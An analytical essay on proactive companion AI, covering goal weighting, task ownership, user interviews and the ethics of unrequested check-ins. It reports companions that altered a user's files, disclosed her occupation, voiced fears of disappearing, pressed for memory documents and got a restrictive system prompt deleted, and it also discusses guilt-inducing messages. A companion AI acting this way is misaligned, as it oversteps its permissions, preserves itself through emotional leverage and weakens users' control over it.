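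CompanionAgent has not been built. Mikeda and Goertzel (2026) propose it as a guide to reflection and meditation in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*. They say that the architecture is not a complete implemented system, and they report no experiments. CompanionAgent's possible actions include empathising, clarifying, guiding the user's breathing and StaySilent. The system scores StaySilent alongside the other actions and chooses the one with the highest score, so it can stay silent for a reason and record that reason.

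The proposal also has a sensible way to limit excessive care. CompanionAgent tries to keep each of its needs, such as competence, nurturing and affiliation, within a target range instead of maximising it. Once the user has had enough comfort, the pressure to give more should fade. But these needs are the agent's, so if a user stays away for three days, an unmet need for affiliation could add to the pressure to write, whatever the user wants. Mikeda and Goertzel do not discuss that case. In their worked example, a student opens a session in distress, which sharply raises the agent's need to nurture. StaySilent is among the candidate actions, but the system chooses to empathise and then guide the student's breathing.

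Their scoring rule is meant to let a strong objection veto an action:

score = sum over goals of [weight × geometric mean of the reasons for × product of (1 − each objection)]

A weak reason lowers a geometric mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. Reasons of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3. However, an objection lowers the score only for the goal it belongs to, so even a total objection may not block a message. Suppose nurturing and legitimacy (staying within ethical and safety limits) each have a weight of 0.5. The question "How are you?" scores 0.8 for nurturing, and a total objection cuts its legitimacy score to 0, so its overall score is 0.4. If silence scores 0.2 for nurturing and 0.5 for legitimacy, its overall score is 0.35, and the system sends the question. To block the message, the designers would have to apply the objection to the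 whole score.

CompanionAgent would also learn less easily when it stays silent than when it speaks. In the worked example, the system judges whether its action succeeded once the user responds. If it stays silent while the user happily finishes the report, it has no response to judge.

### Whose goals the weights serve

Emotional weighting is appealing because a companion with fixed weights would keep asking about the report however the user felt, which a good friend would not do. The grid worlds offer some support, since weights that changed with the situation led to better survival than fixed ones. But that support is limited to survival, the outer network's training objective.

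The high-level goal did not reward collecting fruit. As the outer network trained, survival rose and fruit collection fell. The agent trained directly on survival collected almost no fruit. Liu and colleagues present the remaining fruit collection as a sign of richer behaviour, but the agent collected fruit because its inner controller had learned to, and because doing so did not reduce survival too much.

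The user's report could end up in the same position as the fruit. If the high-level goal rewarded finished reports, training would favour well-timed reminders. If it rewarded users later saying they felt better, training would favour comfort. If it rewarded replies, the network would learn which moods make people reply, and training would discourage silence even when silence was the kindest choice. Training on user retention would be a commercial version of this. Liu and colleagues suggest adding human wellbeing to the high-level goal. That would help only if the system could measure wellbeing, and the available measures are mostly what users say and whether they answer.

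Even when an agent has a good high-level goal, a distress signal can displace goals the user set. The weights add up to 1, so giving more weight to comfort means giving less to the task or to being left alone. In Hilpert and colleagues' terms, a person can close a gap by changing the goal, and a tired user may well decide that the report can wait. If the agent reduces the report's weight because the user seems tired, it makes that decision for them.

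A system can respond to distress without changing the user's priorities. Suppose the user has set the weights to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and the system infers that they are too tired to work. It could keep those weights and lower its estimate of how much a reminder would help the task from 8 to 2. The reminder's score then falls from 5.4 to 1.8, while asking how they are stays at 2.6 and silence at 2.2. The system asks how they are, as it would with a high weight on comfort, but it does so because it predicts a reminder won't help much, not because it has judged what should matter to the user. The prediction can be wrong, but it is easier to check than such a judgement, and easier for the user to dispute.

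Liu and colleagues also propose setting a minimum weight for a protected goal, a safeguard they have not tested. For a user who has asked for quiet, the designer might set a floor of 0.4 on being left alone. But with weights of (0, 0.6, 0.4), the question still scores 5.4 against 4.8 for silence. The floor ensures that the goal affects the scores, but not that the agent stays silent. If the user has said not to write, a gate in the code is the better tool, because it blocks the message whatever the weights are.

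An agent that sets a task aside to comfort the user also needs a way to return to it. Simon's interrupt allowed for a return to the earlier goal, but a set of weights doesn't record that a goal was set aside. If the user mentions on the fourth day that they feel better, a companion that had stored the report as an interrupted task could offer to resume it. A companion that had only lowered the report's weight might keep asking how they feel.

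## Who owns a task the companion takes up

In the invented case, the user said only that the report was unfinished. A companion that offers to resume it behaves as though the user had handed it over. Task ownership covers who decides that a task will be done, who does it, and who answers for the result, and the user's remark leaves all three open. If the user asks for a draft, the user has decided, the companion writes, and the user answers for the text once they hand it in under their own name. If the companion writes the same draft unasked, the only difference is that the companion has decided, but who decides matters most for autonomy.

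### From reminding to acting alone

Five kinds of help give the companion a growing share of the work.

| Kind of help | The companion's part | The user's part |
|---|---|---|
| Reminding | Mentions the report | Decides whether to work on it, and writes it |
| Suggesting | Proposes a next step, such as starting with the summary | Judges the proposal and writes the report |
| Drafting | Writes some or all of the text | Checks it, edits it and hands it in |
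| Acting after approval | Writes the report and sends it once the user agrees | Approves or refuses |
| Acting alone | Writes the report and sends it | Finds out afterwards |

The user's employer will hold the user responsible in every row, even when the companion does the work. In the last row, the user answers for a report they may never have read. The user is also responsible for damage the companion causes. One of the women Feng and colleagues interviewed discovered that her companion had changed files on her computer and disrupted its messaging connection. She had built the system, so she had to deal with the problem, and she cut its permissions to read-only.

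The amount of work a companion does also doesn't show who decided on the task. A reminder about a report takes the same work whether or not the user asked for it, but if they didn't, the companion has decided that they should think about the report this morning. A companion that pays the rent on the first of every month acts alone, but it is carrying out a decision the user made once.

Existing scales tend to merge these questions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs everything the agent does, an approver steps in only for failures and risky actions, and an observer can only watch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts these levels, traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for controlling undersea equipment remotely.

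Such scales suit software that works on jobs people have given it, but they fit companions less well. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an operator level at which an agent does nothing unless the user explicitly invokes it. A companion that sends one unrequested greeting no longer fits that level, even though a greeting matters far less than many things an operator might order.

Users can also approve an action without checking it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists such "meaningless approvals" among its open problems. If the tired user taps "send" at eleven at night without reading the report, they have formally made the decision, but in practice the companion has acted alone and the user has taken on the blame.

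### When the system judges the user exhausted

A signal about the user's emotional state can move a task up or down this table. If the system infers that the user is exhausted, it might take over the report, postpone it or drop the reminder.

Taking over offers the most relief, but only if the draft is good and the user wanted one. Otherwise, a user with an unfinished report now has a draft to read as well. The user gets less practice and may struggle to defend an argument they never worked out. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) draws on research about help between colleagues to argue that unrequested help can also imply that the recipient couldn't manage alone. A person at the end of a hard week may be especially likely to take it that way.

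Postponing a reminder from this morning to tomorrow is milder. It does little harm if the deadline is far off, and it leaves the writing to the user. But the companion may not know the deadline, and the user can't object to a change they haven't heard about. Writing to the user's manager to ask for an extension on the report is a much bigger step, because the companion would be telling somebody else that the user is struggling.

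Dropping the reminder does no harm in the invented case, since nobody set one. If the user had set one, dropping it could be the worst of the three choices. People set reminders because they expect to be tired or distracted later, so a companion that cancels one because the user is tired removes it just when it was meant to help. The user gets a quiet morning but still has all of the work and loses control of its timing. They may also have stopped keeping track of the date because they trusted the reminder.

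The best choice also depends on why the report seems unfinished. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) opens with a similar case, in which an older adult misses a dose of medicine. Software can send another reminder and a robot can bring the tablets, but neither would show whether the person forgot, is confused, has side effects or has refused. Likewise, the user with the report may be exhausted, may be waiting for figures from a colleague, or may have finished it two days ago.

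Ding and colleagues propose a type of agent organised around a person's changing state instead of around tasks. Their paper is a design proposal without a user study. They distinguish between what a system observes, the event it reconstructs, the state it infers, the course it predicts and the action it has authority to take. For example, a system may infer fatigue from an elevated heart rate, but they insist that this inference does not give it permission to intervene.

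That seems right for the report as well. Exhaustion can be a good reason for the companion to write later in the day, or to offer help with one page instead of ten, but it isn't evidence that the user has given up the decision. The companion can ask instead. A question also makes work for a tired person, but "Shall I do the reference list?" is much easier to answer than "How can I help with your report?"

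### GAIA's rule and the school search

The assistant GAIA is instructed to act unprompted only for explicit reminders and tracked tasks, so if a user just mentions an intention, GAIA should only remember it. For example, if the user mentions an unfinished report, GAIA should keep it in memory in case the user brings it up again. If the user says "remind me on Thursday", they have made the decision themselves, and GAIA can write to them on Thursday.

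Code enforces only a small part of this. Feng and colleagues found that GAIA's scheduler checks a task's status before running it, which should stop the system from working on something the user has already finished or cancelled. The distinction between an intention and a task exists only as a prompt instruction. If the model mistook "the report still isn't done" for a request and created a task, the status check would presumably allow the task to run.

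For a tracked task, GAIA's instructions also call for two files, one for the current state of the work and one for dated progress. These files help with the third question of ownership, because a user who finds a wrong figure in a draft can look in them for the source of the error. A companion that acts on passing remarks needs such a record even more, since the user may not know that any work has begun.

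One interviewee's experience was the opposite of what GAIA's rule would produce. She had briefly mentioned to her companion that she regretted not attending a particular school, but had not asked it to do anything. After a scheduled waking, it searched the school's website. She took this as an attempt to find out what had once drawn her there, and was touched that something she had put aside herself "mattered so much to him".

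The interviewers asked whether knowing that a program had triggered the search would change her feelings. She said no. The program only woke the companion, and she saw its choice of activity as "something he decided at that moment".

She has a point, since nobody told the model to look up the school. But she had connected the tools and set up the waking, a company had trained the model, and the subject came from her own remark. Feng and colleagues warn that when developers, users and a model produce an outcome together, people may see it as the agent's decision alone. Who made the decision hardly matters for a search, because reading a public website changes nothing. If the companion had written to the admissions office in her name, she would have had to deal with the reply, even if she believed the choice was the companion's.

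The regret in her remark was also ambiguous. It could have meant that she would love to return to the subject or that she would rather leave it alone, and the model had no good way to distinguish the two. The search turned out well here, but it could easily have reopened something painful for another person.

GAIA's rule would have prevented the search, which she valued as an act of attention because she hadn't requested it. Even with that loss, the rule seems the better default for an app whose developers know nothing about the person using it. Her arrangement was reasonable for her because she had already decided, in general terms, that the companion could choose its own activities. She owned that decision even though she didn't choose the school, whereas someone who merely left notifications on hasn't made such a decision.

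### Wishes attributed to the agent

Some users go further and give the agent goals of its own. Another interviewee built what she called a desire system for Claude, a file for wishes it might not be able to fulfil. She had first come to Claude to satisfy her own desires. She built the file after she began to see Claude as her partner and wanted to respect its desires too. Claude rarely went back to the file.

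A wish file is about as harmless as such a goal can be, since it takes up some storage and commits nobody to anything. The interviewee whose companion had looked up the school went much further, connecting an email account so that her companion could correspond with pen pals, partly to avoid having to read the letters herself. Setting it up exhausted her and the companion used it only a few times, but she didn't regret the effort. A third interviewee deleted much of her system prompt, the standing instructions that shape how the model behaves, after her companion objected that it was too controlling.

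These cases differ in what the companion's wish can affect. The file affects only text, while the email account reaches real people who may not know about the arrangement. The deleted prompt had limited the agent itself, so acting on the companion's simulated preference changed the rules under which it would state its next one.

In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) studied people who use general-purpose chatbots as partners. They analysed 41,867 posts and comments from one Reddit community, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews. Some companions asked their users to write "memory documents", records of the relationship that could survive if the model changed or its memory filled up. Three interviewees had companions that expressed fears of disappearing. Such expressions of vulnerability often strengthened the bond between user and companion.

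When a companion asks for a memory document, it proposes the task and the user does the work, which reverses the usual division of labour. Many users already wanted these documents because software updates had altered companions they were attached to. But a user who writes one out of a wish for continuity is in a different position from one who writes it because the companion said it was afraid.

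Respect for the agent can also make users reluctant to correct it. One interviewee hesitated to control her companion's behaviour and encouraged it to define its own identity. Another described a companion that seemed unwilling to end conversations. Lee and colleagues don't measure how often such feelings change what people do, and their participants came from communities that value these relationships.

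A user can feel obliged to the agent and still act autonomously. Wanting to treat a companion considerately can be one of the user's own reasons, even if they think its wishes are simulated. The obligation starts to reduce autonomy when the user would rather refuse but no longer feels able to, particularly over their own time, money or privacy, or over limits on the agent.

By that standard, the interviewees in Feng and colleagues' study kept a lot of control. The woman with the wish file rarely interfered with what her agent wrote, but when it disclosed her occupation in a forum post, she had it delete and revise the post. The woman who connected the email account refused a camera, even one that stored all its images on her own devices, because she wanted to look her best in front of her partner. She might have considered a camera pointed elsewhere if the companion had strongly requested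 one. She could still refuse, but the companion's wishes had some influence on what she would allow.

A much smaller obligation could affect the user with the report. If the companion writes "I was looking forward to finishing it with you", abandoning the report also means disappointing the companion. The user may have excellent reasons to abandon it that have nothing to do with the companion.

### Help that replaces the user's judgement

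Working out what a hard week meant is also a task that a companion can take over. If it tells the user that they are withdrawing because they feel overwhelmed, it has interpreted the week for them.

*Reflective Agency* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem in journaling software. It compared six apps, including Replika, based on reading their documentation and using them. Day One mostly leaves people to write, with optional templates. Mindsera automatically summarizes the writer's state, with results such as "25% stress and 75% frustration". Rosebud offers prompts that the writer can ignore.

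The team then surveyed 20 people aged 24 to 54 who had used at least one of the apps. Sixteen preferred to begin reflecting always or mostly by themselves, and the other four wanted an equal balance. Eleven wanted the final say over what the journal recorded but were open to suggestions, while five rejected any AI input. Thirteen disagreed that an entry rephrased by AI would reflect their own thoughts. Fifteen found it very helpful when AI expanded on an entry, for instance with further questions, and ten found summaries and tags very helpful.

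Nearly all of these people said they would at least consider an AI's view of their experiences, and 13 chose reminders and notifications as a way to build a journaling habit, more than any other feature. That seems to conflict with the answers of the 16 who preferred to start by themselves, unless they wanted a reminder to open the journal but no guidance about what to find there. A check-in based on those answers would ask how the week went without offering a diagnosis.

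Kim and colleagues conclude that too much automation can erode people's agency. Their survey can't establish that, because it recorded preferences and didn't test whether anyone's judgement had changed. It was also very small, and the team presents it as exploratory.

A companion can be designed to interpret data together with the user. *Designing KRIYA* (Zhu, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype companion that discusses step counts and sleep. KRIYA asks the user to choose a realistic range for the day instead of setting a target. In the evening it compares the result with that range and offers possible reasons for any surprise, such as five straight hours of desk work. The user can accept or dispute a reason. KRIYA also lets users explore how a small change, such as a walk after class, might affect the next day.

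Eighteen college students each tried KRIYA in a single hour-long session. They used invented data and scripted conversations, picking whichever of four scenarios was closest to their own lives. Several valued getting reasons with the numbers, and they used their own experience to confirm or challenge those reasons. One said it was fine for KRIYA to be wrong as long as it was "saying this is just a guess". Another found it weird when KRIYA asked about things they hadn't given it information on. Some wanted to add their own reasons, which the prototype didn't allow.

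The students gave KRIYA a median usability score of 76.25 out of 100, where about 68 is the usual mark for acceptable. No comparison group received the same explanations stated as facts, so the study can't show that the tentative wording kept people thinking for themselves. The study also didn't cover repeated use, and users might stop questioning KRIYA's guesses after a month of plausible ones.

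Ding and colleagues suggest a better test, which would compare direct execution, execution after confirmation, coaching and no help, and later measure how well people manage the task alone. For the user's report, that would mean looking at the next report as well as this one. The worry that help displaces judgement is plausible, but neither the journaling study nor the KRIYA study tested it.

### The case for handing work over

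This caution is hardest on people who are already overloaded, because a companion that returns every decision to them can become one more thing to manage. Zhu and colleagues designed KRIYA partly because health apps leave people to explain their own figures, yet one student said there was a lot going on and wanted to click one thing and be done. Another said they might skip the morning session on a busy day and thought the planning part would be more useful then.

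The journaling survey suggests the same thing. Its respondents wanted more structured guidance when they were sad or anxious than when they were joyful or inspired. Kim and colleagues connect this with Aristotle's example of a sailor who throws cargo overboard in a storm. He would never do this in good weather, but he still chooses to do it, to save the ship. A tired user who says "just write the summary for me" is making much the same kind of choice. If the companion writes the summary unasked, it has made that choice for the user.

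Some tasks also have little to do with competence or self-understanding. Someone who has had a hard week, for example, loses nothing important by letting a companion compare takeaway menus. Ding and colleagues accept that people may delegate routine, low-risk and reversible tasks almost completely. One interviewee in Feng and colleagues' study lets her companion order takeaway food but has it ask before it spends her money.

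An exhausted user is more likely to need the companion's help with a draft, but also more likely to accept a poor one. Ding and colleagues count fatigue and stress among the temporary conditions that can weaken a person's ability to evaluate influence. It therefore helps if users settle the broad terms of delegation while they are rested, for example that the companion may always prepare material but never send it.

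The user can also hand over only part of a report. The companion could format the references and collect the figures while the user keeps the argument, which is the part they will have to defend. Handing over those chores might provide much of the relief.

Permission that a user gives in a bad week should also expire. Ding and colleagues want any change in an agent's role to be explicit, so that a scheduling assistant doesn't become a coach without notice. If the user lets the companion take on the reference list for one report, that permission covers only that list, and the companion should ask again for the next report.

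## Arguments for and against contacting someone for their own good

The user with the unfinished report has not given the companion permission to do anything, so messaging them needs some other justification, usually that it is for their own good. Whether that is true depends on what makes a life go well. Even if it is true, it may not be enough to justify the message, depending on how much it matters that nobody asked the user.

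### Rival accounts of wellbeing and autonomy

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit divided theories of wellbeing into three groups. According to hedonistic theories, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. According to desire-fulfilment theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, even if getting it brings no pleasure. According to objective list theories, some things, such as knowledge or developing one's abilities, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Many of these lists include friendship.

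Autonomy has several meanings too. Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), compared a person's authority over their own life to a state's authority over its territory. On this view, others should not interfere unless invited, even if the person is running their life badly. Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), described autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or change them in light of deeper values.

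The psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci list autonomy as a need, along with competence and closeness to others, in *Self-Determination Theory and the Facilitation of Intrinsic Motivation, Social Development, and Well-Being* (2000). They use "autonomy" to mean the feeling of acting willingly. It doesn't require independence, so someone who gladly relies on a friend can be fully autonomous.

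The table applies these ideas to a check-in that each of the two users imagined earlier receives, one who is working and has their phone in a drawer and one who is in bed.

| Account | Working, phone in a drawer | In bed, hoping nobody asks |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Good if the cheer outweighs the stress of lost time | Unpleasant at first, perhaps a relief by evening |
| Satisfied desires | Bad, since they wanted no interruption | Bad for the wish to be left alone, possibly good for the wish to have the report done |
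| Objective goods | Bad if the work suffers, unless the chat has value beyond how it feels | Good if it gets them back to work or to other people |
| Non-interference | A small intrusion at most | A small intrusion at most, until they tell the companion to stay away |
| Acting on one's own reasons | Bad, since it pulls them away from a plan they chose | Good if it makes them think about what they want, bad if it shames them into working |
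| Self-determination theory | Depends on whether they feel they have to answer | The same, though contact might also meet a need for closeness |

A designer takes a side in this dispute by choosing what to measure. The trial of the companion Auri measured pleasure by asking people how their feelings had changed. A companion that lifted somebody's mood every evening while they saw less and less of their friends would do well on that measure but badly on most objective lists.

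### The case for writing

The argument for proactive outreach has four premises.

1. The user is probably struggling.
2. Contact would probably help.
3. An unneeded message costs the user little.
4. The user would endorse the contact.

If all four are true, it seems that the companion should write.

The first premise looks weak because silence is poor evidence of distress. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. When the public interferes in purely personal conduct, he wrote, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". A companion AI that has only two remarks and a three-day silence to go on knows less about the user than most neighbours who interfere.

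But the argument doesn't need "probably". People take an umbrella when the chance of rain is well under a half, because carrying one is a small nuisance and getting soaked is a larger one. Let p be the chance that a message helps, b the good it does if it helps, and c the harm it does if it doesn't. Sending the message is worthwhile on balance if

p × b > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (b + c)

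If helping someone does ten times as much good as an unwanted message does harm, p, the chance that a message helps, has to exceed 1/11, or about 9%. In the earlier invented example, about 30% of the users flagged by a detector were in distress. If a message helps half of those, p is 15%, which is above the threshold. Only 5% of all silent users were in distress, so p for that group is 2.5%, which is below it. If the good is only five times the harm, the threshold rises to 17% and even the flagged users fall below it. Nobody has measured that ratio, and a company that wants to send messages can easily pick one that justifies sending them.

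The second premise holds only if a struggling person needs a message from a companion. A sympathetic question won't help much if they need a deadline extension. Messaging people at their lowest could also teach them to turn to the companion first. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues accept in *All Too Human?* that human-like design often has benign effects, but warn that emotional connections to such systems can infringe on people's autonomy through over-reliance.

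One reply to the concern that companion AI displaces human contact is that the alternative is often no contact at all. If a person has nobody to ring at eleven at night, a message from the companion isn't displacing anyone at that moment, and a good message might suggest ringing someone in the morning. Such messages could plausibly help some people and make others more dependent, but argument alone can't establish the proportions.

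A single message is a trivial burden, but designers set rules for when messages are sent. If a companion writes after every three-day silence, its users can no longer be silent for three days without triggering a message. A user on holiday may send a quick "all fine" on day two to prevent the check-in, and so lose the break they wanted. A count of annoyed recipients will miss this burden because it falls on people who never receive a check-in.

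Most of this burden disappears if users can turn the feature off easily and without feeling that they have hurt anyone. The companion can also say that a message needs no reply. The third premise therefore holds for only some products.

The last premise resembles an idea in Dworkin's earlier article *Paternalism* (1972). He described parents' restrictions on children as a wager that the child will later see that the restrictions were wise, and called this "future-oriented consent". Having a companion AI message an adult unasked is a similar wager. But the message can help produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. A lonely person who feels better after a message will probably be glad of it, and might be just as glad of one that left them more dependent.

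People can also approve of each exchange but dislike the overall pattern. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) analysed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 participants to study how people treat language models as authorities on personal questions, such as whether to leave a job or a partner. Participants were often unaware that they used AI this way and were dissatisfied when they saw the analysis. They had chosen to ask these questions, however, and may not resemble users of companion AI. Still, if people misjudge how much they rely on a system they consult themselves, their approval of one check-in is weak evidence that they would endorse a year of them.

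A companion AI could ask the user on the first evening, "If you go quiet, would you like me to write?" The designer would then have the user's answer instead of a prediction that the user would approve. Because the question takes five seconds to ask, predicted approval is a poor excuse for contacting someone without having asked.

### Whether an ignorable message is paternalistic

Even if a companion AI does more good than harm by writing first, the user may have a right to be left alone. Paternalism means acting on someone without their consent for their own good. Mill opposed compelling people for their own good, but he accepted talking to them. He wrote that advice and encouragement could be offered to a person, "even obtruded on him", as long as that person remained the final judge. A notification asking how the week went is a very mild intrusion, and it falls outside Dworkin's 1972 definition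 of paternalism, which covered interference with a person's liberty of action.

Dworkin later found that definition too narrow. In his 1988 book, the test is whether one person tries to substitute their judgement for another's, for the other's benefit. Seana Shiffrin argues similarly in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000) that the insult lies in treating one's own judgement as superior about something that is properly the other person's decision, which someone can do without restricting anybody's liberty.

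This broader test seems better for companions because it distinguishes between messages that a test of coercion would treat the same. The user could ignore both "How are you?" and "You've been withdrawing, so I've moved your reminder to Friday", but the companion makes a judgement for the user only in the second.

Being able to ignore a message also protects people less than it seems to, since they have usually read it by the time they decide to ignore it. Some messages are designed to make ignoring them harder. "I've been waiting for you" uses the agent's simulated feelings to make the user feel bad about not replying, which is closer to manipulation than to paternalism. If the sender's real aim is to bring the user back to the app, the message isn't paternalistic, because paternalism requires concern for the person's good. Without that concern, the message is harder to defend.

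Mill argued that if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, others may seize him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Feinberg built a general principle on such cases, called soft paternalism. It permits intervention when a harmful choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or when a temporary intervention is needed to find out whether it is voluntary. Hard paternalism also permits overriding choices that people have made freely and knowing the risks.

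Suppose a user sets a reminder for a report due tomorrow, then dismisses the reminder without opening the file. To check whether that choice is voluntary, the companion can ask, "It's due tomorrow. Did you mean to leave it?" This check is legitimate only until the user answers. If they say yes and the companion keeps asking, it is overriding their choice.

Feinberg's principle is also limited to harmful choices, and not writing to an app for three days is hardly one. Ordinary tiredness or low mood cannot count as making a choice nonvoluntary either. If they did, the companion could review nearly everything the user decided in a bad week, and soft paternalism would become hard paternalism. Feinberg wanted the standard of voluntariness to rise with the danger and permanence of the choice. A companion therefore needs very little assurance that the choice is voluntary before it accepts that someone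 is skipping a report, and far more before it accepts that someone wants to die.

### Four users

A user who mentions a hard week and then stops writing has neither invited nor refused contact. One light message seems permissible, mainly because they mentioned the hard week, but it doesn't seem obligatory. The message should stick to what they said and not speculate about why they stopped writing. If they don't reply, a second message would rest on the same guess as the first, so the companion should have a new reason before sending one.

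Now suppose the user had said, "Please don't message me this week." A theory based only on wellbeing could still favour writing if the expected benefit were high enough. Feinberg's view rules it out, because the user gets to decide who contacts them. I think almost everyone would side with Feinberg here, partly out of respect for the user's decision. The request also gives an innocent explanation for the user's silence, which weakens the case for worrying.

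People who tell a companion "leave me alone" may be speaking in a temper and not mean it. The companion should find out when they say it, by asking whether they mean tonight or the whole week. It shouldn't send a message on day three to check, because that message would go against the request.

A different problem arises when advance consent, meaning permission the user gives beforehand for contact in stated circumstances, conflicts with what the user says later. Suppose a user tells the companion, "If I go quiet for three days, write to me, even if I tell you to stop." After three days of silence it writes, and the user tells it to stop. It is unclear which instruction the companion should follow.

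The classic precedent, included in Dworkin's 1972 article, is Odysseus, who orders his crew to tie him to the mast and disregard any later order to release him because he knows what the Sirens' song will do to him. Dworkin thought the crew were entitled to ignore Odysseus's change of mind, since it was exactly what he wanted to guard against. The case is easy because the song has a known effect, the danger is death, the ship will soon be out of earshot, and the crew gain nothing by keeping him tied up.

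A user who tells a companion to stop may be in the low mood they predicted, or may simply find the messages irritating. Parfit described a young Russian nobleman who signs a document promising his land to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it, and he asks her not to do so if he loses his ideals in middle age. When he later asks her to revoke it, he is not under a spell, as Odysseus was. He has changed his mind, and it is far less obvious that she should follow his earlier wishes. Most people who stop wanting check-ins are more like the nobleman than Odysseus, and the company that sends the messages, unlike Odysseus's crew, may profit from holding them to the earlier agreement.

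So the present objection should normally prevail. The companion can mention the earlier request once in its reply and ask whether the user wants to cancel it, which requires no outreach because the user has just written. The earlier permission deserves more weight if the user has a history of dangerous episodes, described the warning signs in advance and named a person to contact. In that kind of arrangement, a clinician's involvement is much more important than the app's persistence.

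On the first evening, the fourth user has said something that suggests they may be thinking of suicide. The case for contact is much stronger here on every theory, because death is irreversible and suicidal people are often not thinking clearly. Dworkin rejected an absolute prohibition on suicide but thought rational people could agree to an enforced waiting period. Asking someone whether they are safe and giving them details of a crisis line restricts them far less than a waiting period would.

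I think a companion AI could still send one message for a user's own good, even if the user has asked it not to make contact. But users who learn that certain words override their request may stop saying them. A company can reduce that risk by explaining the exception before anyone needs it, in plain language and outside the terms of service. Contacting relatives or emergency services is different, because a false alarm would expose the user to people they may have had good reasons not to tell.

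Timing matters more than the philosophy suggests. A companion that notices the warning on the first evening can respond while the person is still there. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on a ChatGPT update meant to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. It reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its desired behaviour. Those are replies to people who are talking. A check-in three days later is a poor substitute for getting that first reply right. (Legal duties in a crisis are a separate question.)

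### The friend who calls

People often defend check-ins by comparing them to what a good friend would do. A good friend who heard about someone's hard week would phone after three days of silence, and nobody would call it paternalism.

*The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to test such comparisons. An abstract of the same paper, titled *Beyond Interaction*, lists benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care among the values of appropriate relationships between people. Manzini and colleagues use these values to ask which features of a relationship between a user and an AI assistant are likely to do harm. They discuss four risks: direct emotional or physical harm, fewer opportunities for personal development, exploitation of emotional dependence, and material dependence on a system without adequate commitment to the user's needs.

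A check-in from a companion AI could do the user good, but it is harder to compare with a friend's call as a sign of care. A friend's call means something partly because the friend gives up an evening to make it and could have called somebody else. A company can send the same message to a million silent users for next to nothing, so a user who receives one learns very little about how much they matter. The friend also knows more about the user. They may remember that the user always goes quiet before a deadline, and they can hear from the first "hello" whether this is a bad moment.

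The risk about commitment seems to me the most serious for the comparison between a companion AI and a friend. A friend who rings takes on a small responsibility for what comes next. If the user says they feel terrible, the friend stays on the line and may come round. If the friend pries, the user can get angry and the friend can apologise. A companion AI can keep talking, but the company behind it can close the service or change the model, as some users have already found.

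Contact from a companion AI can have advantages over contact from a friend. Some people would much rather answer a question from software than worry a friend again. They don't owe the software any support in return, and they can stop mid-sentence without explaining.

The norms for contacting someone also vary with the role. A dentist's receptionist may ring about a missed appointment but shouldn't ask whether the patient is lonely. A company that sells a companion as a friend invites people to judge it by the norms of friendship. If it relies on those norms to justify calling after a hard week, it also has to stop when asked and not use the call to sell something.

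### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

Some people use ChatGPT and Claude as companions, so the principles OpenAI and Anthropic set for their models are relevant here too. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, presents five underlying values, including human agency and care.

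Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI defines facilitating human agency as strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves". This is closer to Dworkin's idea of autonomy than to Feinberg's, because a model could support it by speaking up as well as by not interfering. The company defines care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing reliable work, which sounds more like a conscientious professional than a friend. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets that OpenAI removed or played down language about kindness and loving humanity, which he considers more than a matter of style.

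Mowshowitz also quotes the passage most relevant to check-ins, in which OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgement with its own, "risking paternalism or worse". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

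This rules out the fourth premise as a source of permission, so a companion can't message a user on the grounds that they would have said yes. A predicted no should surely still count against sending a message, since staying silent because of a guess takes no decision away from the user.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar restraint. The company doesn't want models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative, and wants them to follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users within a chain of command. But this restrains the model much more than it restrains a developer who decides that the companion should send check-ins. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that developers and users can change most of the rules, and that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

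*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes the values the company wants its model Claude to have. It asks Claude to respect users' right to decide matters "within their own life and purview", and also to give weight to their long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. Its position on legal but very dangerous choices is close to Mill's, in that Claude can express concern but should accept that the decision is the user's.

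Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. Claude can give emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, but should also show that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Anthropic wants Claude to be "engaging" only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds real value to their lives, not out of compulsion. The constitution also appeals to flourishing, which sounds like an objective good, while endorsement on reflection sounds like a considered desire, so it draws on more than one theory of wellbeing. The two standards will usually agree, but they conflict when a user has thought hard about it and still prefers the companion to people.

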